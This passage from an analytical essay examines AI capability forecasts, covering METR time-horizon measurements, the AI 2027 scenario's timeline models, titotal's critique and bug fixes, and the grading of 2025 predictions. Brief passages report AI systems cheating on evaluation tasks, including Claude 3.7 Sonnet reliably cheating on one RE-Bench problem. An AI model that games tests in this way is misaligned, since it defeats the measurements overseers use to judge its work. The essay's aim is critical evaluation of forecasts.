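| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
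|---|---|
| As failure, the standard rule | 11.3 h (5–40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h (13–11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 h |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first is below Cotra's 20th percentile for the end of 2026 and the second is far above her 80th, so a forecaster has to specify how the judge should treat cheating. The standard rule is sensible, but it can underestimate ability, since a system that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

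### Very long tasks

Adding longer tasks may not fully solve the problem, because long projects can often be divided into shorter tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them at once. Cotra points out that most month-long software projects can also be divided into parts. If AI agents can complete 80-hour tasks and manage one another, they might be able to work on projects of almost any length. The time horizon could then grow faster than exponentially.

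She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two times are similar on METR's existing tasks, but they could differ so much on longer projects that a forecast of one would no longer apply to the other.

### METR's newest estimates

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR released on 20 November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

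If a work week is 40 hours, this gives a provisional score for the forecasts of the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The last column shows each error in doublings, which is negative if the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Hours | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change from November 2025 | 5 | −3.0 |
| Doubling every seven months | 18 | −1.1 |
| Cotra, January | 24 | −0.7 |
| Doubling every four months | 48 | +0.3 |
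| Doubling every 89 days | 110 | +1.5 |
| Cotra, March | More than 100 | At least +1.3 |

Cotra's January forecast looks better than her March one. Forty hours was her original 80th percentile, so that result would be only moderately surprising. Her March guess could still turn out right, but going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months if task length doubles every 3.6 months. She may have reacted too strongly to one uncertain estimate, although she was right that 24 hours was too low.

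The four-month trend did best, but a forecaster in January would have had to choose it over two other trends from the same data. The scores are also rough, because the 40-hour figure is rounded and second-hand, the new tasks differ from those the forecasts were about, and the year isn't over.

Longer horizons don't mean that AI systems have improved equally at everything. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required more judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

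### Horizons on real work

AI may be able to complete much longer tasks in tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

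The 26.7 hours come from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. The highest 80% horizon in METR's data file, Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure and 20 times Google's.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. Even a small share of such tasks greatly shortens an 80% horizon. Suppose that a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 71 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, the system has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, this reduces its 80% horizon to about 7 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

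Naam's evidence about growth is harder to explain this way. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon, but if the slope also stayed constant, the horizon would still double at the same rate. Either AI systems are improving more slowly at real work than on tests, or staff gave them increasingly hard tasks over those months, as people tend to do when a tool improves.

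## What AI 2027 predicted and the models behind its dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues also had to account for the gap between tests and real work when they chose dates for AI 2027. Their two models of when AI will take over programming start from METR's results and add time for what the tests leave out.

### The dated predictions

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up research on the next. The AI R&D uplift is the size of this speed-up, so an uplift of 4 means the company makes four months' worth of progress on its algorithms in one month.

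The table lists the main predictions by Kokotajlo and colleagues that someone could check.

| Period | Kind | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Benchmark scores | 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Mid-2025 | Use of AI | Personal assistants struggle to find users; coding agents sometimes save days of work; the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month |
| Late 2025 | Computing power | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever, at a cost of about $100 billion, for models such as Agent-1 (4 × 10²⁷ calculations in training) |
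| Agent-1, from late 2025 | Benchmark scores | 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench, level with top human experts |
| Early 2026 | AI R&D uplift | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | Government | China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to concentrate it in one guarded zone |
| Late 2026 | Public and government | US stocks rise 30% in the year; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington; the Defense Department starts to hire OpenBrain |
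| March 2027 | Time horizon and uplift | AI completes tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability; uplift reaches 4 |
| Later in 2027 | AI R&D uplift | 50 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the website also has a dashboard that updates as the reader scrolls through the story, showing figures such as OpenBrain's revenue and valuation.

OpenBrain is fictional, so a grader has to choose a real company to compare it with. One company may lead in revenue while another leads in computing power, and a grader who picks the leader separately for each measure will find faster progress than one who follows a single company.

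### Predictions that were already true

Some of the predictions for mid-2025 described products that people could already buy in April. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, could order food. Devin, a coding agent, took instructions through the chat program Slack. The scenario's footnote about expensive agents cites a subscription that OpenAI was already selling.

A tracker posted in May 2025 gave AI 2027 "100% accuracy" so far. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) objects that the predictions the tracker marked as correct were obvious, very general or already true. According to this post, the scenario's mid-2025 chapter contains only two numerical predictions, the scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified.

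Those two predictions were real forecasts, because persistence would have missed both by a wide margin. The scenario gives Operator's 38% as the starting score on OSWorld. Reaching 65% within a few months would require a rise of 1.11 in log-odds, while the best score had risen by only 0.85 between April and December 2024.

AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified but gave no starting score. The forecast was a gain of 23 points in about four months if the start is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 62%, or 15 points if it is the model's other score of 70%.

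Several later predictions also went well beyond what had been achieved by April 2025. Agent-1's training takes 200 times as many calculations as GPT-4's, and its RE-Bench score of 1.3 is about twice the best score at that time (roughly 0.6). The predictions about 2027 are bolder still, but they depend on the earlier ones because each agent in the scenario helps build the next.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

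The central milestone is the Superhuman Coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. Nikola Jurkovic was then a Harvard student and a part-time intern at METR.

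AI 2027's simpler model extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. The table gives the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
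| Chance that doubling times stay constant / shrink / grow | 45% / 45% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Uplift from a Superhuman Coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |

Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company would probably be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code.

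Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of ten years takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is 73 months, from March 2025 to April 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is only 37 months, ending in April 2028. Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours takes ten doublings, or 45 months at the constant pace and 29 months at the accelerating one. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long, but at the accelerating pace it takes only eight more months to reach.

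The model then adds the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and subtracts the time by which companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. It also includes an uplift for AI's help with research, which starts at about 1.1 and rises to the uplift a Superhuman Coder would provide. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and the uplift speeds up only the algorithmic half. An uplift of 8.5 therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

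A program draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

### Why the accelerating curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

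As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. The curve therefore passes every possible time horizon by December 2028.

| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon | Months if doublings shrink by 10% | Months if they stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43.1 | 135 |
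| 40 | 137 million years | 44.3 | 180 |

The simulation stops at the threshold for a Superhuman Coder, so it never reaches an infinite horizon. But the limit still affects the results, because an accelerating run reaches even a very long threshold before the limit date. That date depends heavily on a. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the limit moves to September 2032, and if each takes 15% less, it moves to September 2027. The April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run.

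### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which starts with the date when AI systems saturate RE-Bench. He and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven problems, about what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They left out one problem because a system could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

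They fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of about 2.0 to past record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their own judgement to set the simulation's input ranges. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

A system that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from a Superhuman Coder. The model therefore adds a series of gaps, each ending at a harder milestone than the last. The table gives the median estimates of these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

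| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

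These numbers rest largely on judgement. To account for the lack of tests and clear instructions, Lifland first guessed that a system would lose 1 to 18 months of progress without repeated, automatically scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is vaguer still, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier milestones would already have required some of the same skills. He had an AI model, o3-mini, combine the three ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

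The simulation samples the gaps with correlation, so a run with one long gap tends to have other long ones. It adds the gaps up, speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research, and subtracts the time by which companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. It also slows the growth in computing power and research staff from about 2028, because companies may not be able to keep raising their spending.

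| Median date for the Superhuman Coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | February 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | – | – |

The overall forecasts are later than the models' dates, or about the same, because they allow for things the models omit. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which gives FutureSearch's view, mentions government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and companies that have setbacks or other priorities.

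*Comments on AI 2027* criticises the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI crosses the old ones. Lifland and Jurkovic's "anything else" row is meant to cover these unforeseen gaps, but nobody can know in advance whether three or five months is enough. FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for them.

### titotal's critique of the curve

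In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the models and their code. In it, titotal argues that the models have little support from data and that their structure is hard to justify.

Much of the critique concerns the accelerating curve. titotal fitted both this curve and an alternative that also accelerates but never reaches infinity to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fit the past data about equally well. For 2030, the original curve gave an infinite time horizon and the alternative gave a horizon of a few months. By choosing different curves and giving different reasons to ignore some of the data, titotal produced six forecasts for the Superhuman Coder, ranging from less than a year away to never.

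AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) agrees that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for an accelerating curve. It relies on two other arguments for that curve. First, an AI system that is better than people at every coding task could complete any task a person can, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon can't become infinite by a finite date unless it grows faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks more easily than specialised knowledge does. AI Futures Project would now give the accelerating curve a higher probability than its original 45%.

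The first argument shows at most that growth must accelerate at some point before such a system exists, not that it had started to accelerate by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland's estimates suggest that the acceleration starts later. When he compared the difficulty of different jumps in task length, his answers implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and about 30% less as they lengthen from weeks to years.

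The time horizons measured by spring 2026 couldn't show whether doubling times were constant or shrinking. Assuming AI doesn't speed up AI research, the model's median inputs give an 80% time horizon in April 2026 of 1.9 hours if doubling times stay constant and 2.4 hours if they shrink. Both are within METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview, 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The two projections for December 2026 are further apart, at 6.3 and 15.6 hours.

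### The starting value

The formula for the infinite date, T/a, doesn't contain the current time horizon. titotal pointed out that the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if AI systems could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the change delayed arrival in the runs without the accelerating curve.

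AI Futures Project replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so lowering the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If each takes 10% less time than the one before and the doubling time at 15 minutes is 4.5 months, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and the curve would take about 163 years to reach infinity.

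This answers the nanosecond test well. But the forecast still depends just as much on T and a, and the data available in 2025 provided little information about a.

### Errors in the code and the RE-Bench step

titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about earlier years. It gave an uplift of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI assistance had slowed research down. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024.

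The cause was a bug. Halfway to the Superhuman Coder, the program set the uplift to the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, as follows:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The program had therefore overestimated how much AI speeds up research. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. The corrected accelerating curve also matched METR's older results better, but AI Futures Project attributed this largely to luck because nobody had checked the match before publication.

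In the other model, titotal found that the simulation never used the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, only the forecasters' own ranges. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left out those ranges, which it did include. AI Futures Project agreed that the explanation was unclear and that the model's parts fitted together poorly. For example, Lifland used a three-month doubling time to estimate the gap for complex codebases, although by titotal's calculation the accelerating curve would already have shortened the doubling time to 1.2 months.

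titotal's objection to the ceiling of 2.0 was weaker. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve showed RE-Bench as already close to saturation at a score of about 0.6. titotal didn't believe this result either, and used it to show that the data couldn't determine the ceiling. AI systems later scored above 1, so Lifland and Jurkovic were right to set the ceiling by judgement, even if 2.0 was too high.

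AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and paid the same amount to Peter Johnson, whose comments had led to most of the May 2025 changes. The largest of those changes allowed for diminishing returns to research and added 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast. Together, the corrections moved that model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced its estimated chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

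AI Futures Project considers such changes normal in a new field, and argues that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal objects to people making major life decisions based on such a model, and recommends plans that would work under very different futures. The corrections give some support to both positions. The claim that 2027 was possible still held after them, but a median that moves by 27 months after two outsiders read the code is too unstable to plan around.

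In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### A graph that didn't come from the model

A graph in AI 2027 shows a curve that runs through METR's past results and, in March 2027, reaches tasks that take people years. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. titotal noticed that the model used 10%, and that none of the published code produced the curve. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

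This mattered because people used the graph to judge the forecast. When new OpenAI models fell near its curve, Alexander wrote that they seemed to support one of the scenario's predictions. Kokotajlo said they were consistent with that prediction but that it was "way too early to call".

Lifland confirmed that the curve was only a rough illustration. AI Futures Project later found that a bug had also given it the wrong shape. The program was meant to make each doubling of the horizon 15% easier, but it instead made each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm* 15% easier. For example, with horizons in minutes, the logarithm doubles between 4 and 16 minutes, and again between 16 and 256.

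AI Futures Project apologised and published a new version of the graph that includes real runs of the model. It also correctly pointed out that the faulty curve was higher in 2025 than the typical run that reaches a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, so new results would have looked like stronger evidence for fast progress if the graph had shown the model's own forecast. However, people compared new results with the faulty curve for months before anyone noticed the error, and a good match with that curve did not test the model.

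### The year in the title

According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before the scenario was published. He did so mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, one of the models published in support of the scenario.

His most likely year was still 2027, and Lifland's models gave similar results in April 2025. The most likely year for a Superhuman Coder was 2026 in the time-horizon model and 2027 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland's own overall median was 2030.

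Critics answer that few readers make this distinction, and that most will take a year in a title as the forecast. The news coverage supports them. *Inc.*, for example, ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Even readers who followed the subject closely could get the dates wrong. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had made the change about two months before publication.

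AI Futures Project denies that its members were ever confident about 2027, but concedes that it didn't report their medians "very prominently". In November 2025 it added a note about the difference to the top of the scenario.

The authors' account of what they believed is accurate, and they had published their later medians in April 2025, but they chose a title that was easy to misread. The scenario was faster than their medians, which affects how to interpret its grades. AI Futures Project put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at about 70–90%, but both compare actual progress with the scenario, not with the medians.

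### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The foreword to AI 2027 cites the success of an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He published that forecast, an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and he wrote it one year at a time, much as he and his colleagues later wrote AI 2027.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions.

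| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The success rate is 54% if partly correct predictions count as wrong and 67% if they count as half correct. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

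The grades are rough. According to *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. The predictions also vary in difficulty, so counting the correct ones doesn't show how impressive they were.

Kokotajlo's best predictions concern how people would use language models. He expected AI systems to write notes to themselves before answering, which resembles how current models reason. For 2025, he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer, in teams he called "bureaucracies". He also expected training runs costing more than $100 million, and an "age of the AI assistant" in 2026.

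Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about his essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. He had expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they were late and the shortage got worse. He had also expected AI propaganda to push political groups onto separate versions of the internet, and now thinks he was probably wrong. He expected companies to build AI agents by training language models to play games, but they mostly trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

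Kokotajlo's timing errors went both ways. Astral Codex Ten notes that he predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He also predicted that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots in 2026, and the actual number is above a billion. The essay therefore doesn't suggest that he generally expects things to happen too early.

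It is harder to judge how surprising the essay was in 2021. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asks whether the best-informed people at the time would have found it fairly ordinary, as many of them now find AI 2027. If so, its success is evidence that this group understood AI well, and only partly evidence of Kokotajlo's own skill.

When asked how much his 2021 essay should raise people's trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo told Collier "certainly not zero, but not infinite". AI 2027 covers fewer years than the essay but far more technological change. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the essay up to AGI but stopped at 2026, so it didn't test his judgement about how much AI would speed up its own development, which largely determines what happens in AI 2027 after the Superhuman Coder arrives.

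## Grading the AI 2027 predictions for 2025

On 12 February 2026, AI Futures Project published its own grades for AI 2027's predictions about 2025, using data up to the end of that year. It concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

### The results by category

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Result | Pace multiplier |
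|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical model run | – | – | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | – | – | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
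| AI R&D uplift | – | About the level once assumed for April 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | – | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench Verified multiplier is (74.5 − 72)/(85 − 72) = 0.19. Lifland wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue and valuation averaged 80% and that valuation alone was at 44%, so the revenue multiplier must have been 116%.

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the rise to $500 billion takes two to three months, depending on whether "June" means the start or the end of the month. The actual rise took about six months, so the pace was between 0.33 and 0.5 times the scenario's.

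### The starting score on SWE-bench Verified

The grading used a starting score of 72%, which AI 2027 had not specified. This score probably comes from o3, because Epoch AI gives 71.7% as the best score at the time of the 2025 survey if o3 is included. Other starting scores give very different multipliers.

| Starting score | Score by the end of August 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (the grading) | 74.5% | 0.19 |
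| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts) | 74.5% | 0.29 |
| 65% (Augment Agent, March 2025) | 74.5% | 0.48 |
| 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt) | 74.5% | 0.54 |
| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts) | 80.2% (Claude Sonnet 4, several attempts) | 0.67 |

The last two rows are the fairest, because one compares only single-attempt scores and the other compares only scores from several attempts. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore seem to have graded themselves too harshly here. The forecast was still 10.5 points too high for a single attempt, whichever starting score is used.

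The forecast looks like a straight-line extension of earlier scores. Commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a check from July 2025, listed the one-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models as 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025. Scores rose by about 3.6 points a month over that period, and six more months at this rate gives 84% at the end of August. The next Sonnet model, in May, scored 72.7%, still on the straight line. One commenter extended the line and got 83% for the end of August, but scores then almost stopped rising. A straight line in log-odds through the June 2024 and February 2025 scores gives 80% for the end of August, which would have roughly halved the forecast's error.

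### Two curves for one time horizon

The two multipliers for the time horizon come from the same measurements. For the higher one, AI Futures Project used a typical simulation run among those that reach a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. For the lower one, it used the curve on AI 2027's own graph, which was too high in 2025 because of a bug. It estimates that its newer model would have given a multiplier between the two if the model had existed in April 2025.

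Readers in 2025 saw only the graph, so 0.66 is the grade for the forecast they received. The 1.04 grade is a better test of the model, but it is weak evidence that a Superhuman Coder will arrive in March 2027, because model runs with much later arrival dates also fit the 2025 time horizons.

### Computing power

The scenario's predictions about computing power are based on Dean's (2025) supplement, *Compute Forecast*. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 18 million by the end of the year, and spending on AI data centres to reach $400 billion in 2025.

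These forecasts started from public plans. For example, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it would go on AI servers, up from 55% the year before, so he forecast $56 billion of spending on servers. He also assumed that chip efficiency would keep improving by a factor of 1.35 a year. Such forecasts can fail, but good grades for them mainly show that companies carried out their plans, and provide little evidence about how capable the resulting AI systems would be.

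The largest training run is the possible exception. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 took 10²⁷ calculations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4. AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had used substantially more computation to train a model than GPT-4.5 took. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, before the scenario was published. AI Futures Project describes its uncertainty as extremely wide, since companies don't publish these figures.

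### Why the uplift figure is so low

AI R&D uplift matters most for the later part of the scenario but is the hardest quantity to observe. Kokotajlo and colleagues had no good measurements of it when they wrote the scenario, and they assumed that AI was already speeding up research somewhat.

A METR trial then found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, in data from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift. They now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario.

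Lifland explained that the 17% comes from comparing the new estimate of current uplift with the old, unrevised estimate for April 2025. To illustrate the effect, suppose the scenario starts with an uplift of 1.25 and forecasts 1.50. Later evidence lowers the starting value to 1.05, and the best estimate for the end of the period is 1.30.

| Calculation | Pace |
|---|---|
| Old start: (1.30 − 1.25)/(1.50 − 1.25) | 0.20 |
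| New start, same target: (1.30 − 1.05)/(1.50 − 1.05) | 0.56 |
| New start, same predicted gain: (1.30 − 1.05)/0.25 | 1.00 |

The uplift in this example grew exactly as much as predicted, but the first calculation gives a pace of 0.20. Kokotajlo made the same point on Second Thoughts, writing that the line has a similar slope but "the whole line is shifted down". In the same discussion, Lifland described progress as 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a pace of 0.83. That must be a mistake, because his own method can't give a pace of 0.83 when uplift had barely passed its old starting value.

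This result is clearer when expressed as a delay. If uplift in December 2025 was at the level the scenario assumed for April, it was about eight months behind. If it then grew at the predicted rate, it would stay eight months behind, and a milestone due in March 2027 would arrive in November 2027. If progress instead continued at 17% of the predicted pace, the same milestone would arrive in 2036.

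Kokotajlo thinks the grade is arguably too harsh. It is too harsh as a measure of growth, but the smaller-than-predicted speed-up is still a failure of the forecast, because the scenario's later events depend on how much AI speeds up research as well as on how fast the speed-up grows.

The revised estimate is also uncertain. METR's trial measured coding on open-source projects, whereas uplift covers all algorithmic research, including the time experiments take. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. More developers refused to take part than in the first trial because they didn't want to work without AI, so the results probably understate the speed-up, and METR considers them unreliable.

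Surveys suggest the opposite. The median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if this is right, the uplift to their work as a whole is much smaller. If coding is half the work, doubling its speed means the whole job takes 75% as long, an uplift of 1.33. METR's trial also found that people are poor judges of their own speed.

### How averaging sets the headline

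AI Futures Project averaged the same grades in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, so they account for almost half the weight in the mean of 0.75. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged 0.53. If the seven averaged 0.9, the other eight averaged 0.62.

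The median is the eighth-highest of the 15 values, so it depends on computing power too. It also doesn't reflect how far the slowest quantities lagged, so the SWE-bench Verified multiplier could have been zero without changing it.

AI Futures Project prefers the category averages because most of its uncertainty about dates is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power. Averaging by category also makes statistical sense because predictions about chip output, data-centre spending and companies' shares of the world's chips tend to be right or wrong together. If the errors in these seven predictions have an average correlation of 0.5, the predictions contain only as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent ones.

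The category averages are therefore a more defensible measure of AI progress, but with few categories, a single odd one has a large effect. If there are five equal categories, one for each area discussed above, changing uplift from 0.17 to 1 adds 17 points to the mean, which is about the whole difference between the two methods. The choice of starting score for SWE-bench Verified could add up to 10 points more.

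The 65% headline therefore looks more precise than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have avoided much of the problem by publishing the categories, their weights and the starting values in April 2025. They did publish the alternative averages along with their preferred ones, and they chose a less flattering headline than the alternatives.

Second Thoughts argued that even 65% is too generous, because it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift is the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world and was growing faster than predicted. Second Thoughts replied that revenue was very high for such a new technology, but lower than the benchmark scores would suggest. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

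### The predictions without numbers

The favourable verdict on these predictions depends partly on how many of them were risky. The table gives AI Futures Project's grades and the main reason each prediction was or wasn't risky in April 2025.

| Prediction | Grade | Risk when made |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Seems correct | Low: Operator was already on sale |
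| The best agents are unreliable and cost hundreds of dollars a month | Broadly accurate | Low: such a subscription existed |
| Developers train models on a written set of rules and can't check whether the training worked | True | None: already true |
| Coding agents act more like employees and sometimes save days of work | Fairly accurate | Moderate: agents existed, but few could work alone for long |
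| AI gives substantial help to people designing bioweapons | On track | Moderate |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | Wrong: 0 to 2 months | High: a specific number |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 | Possible counterexample | High: one incident refutes it |

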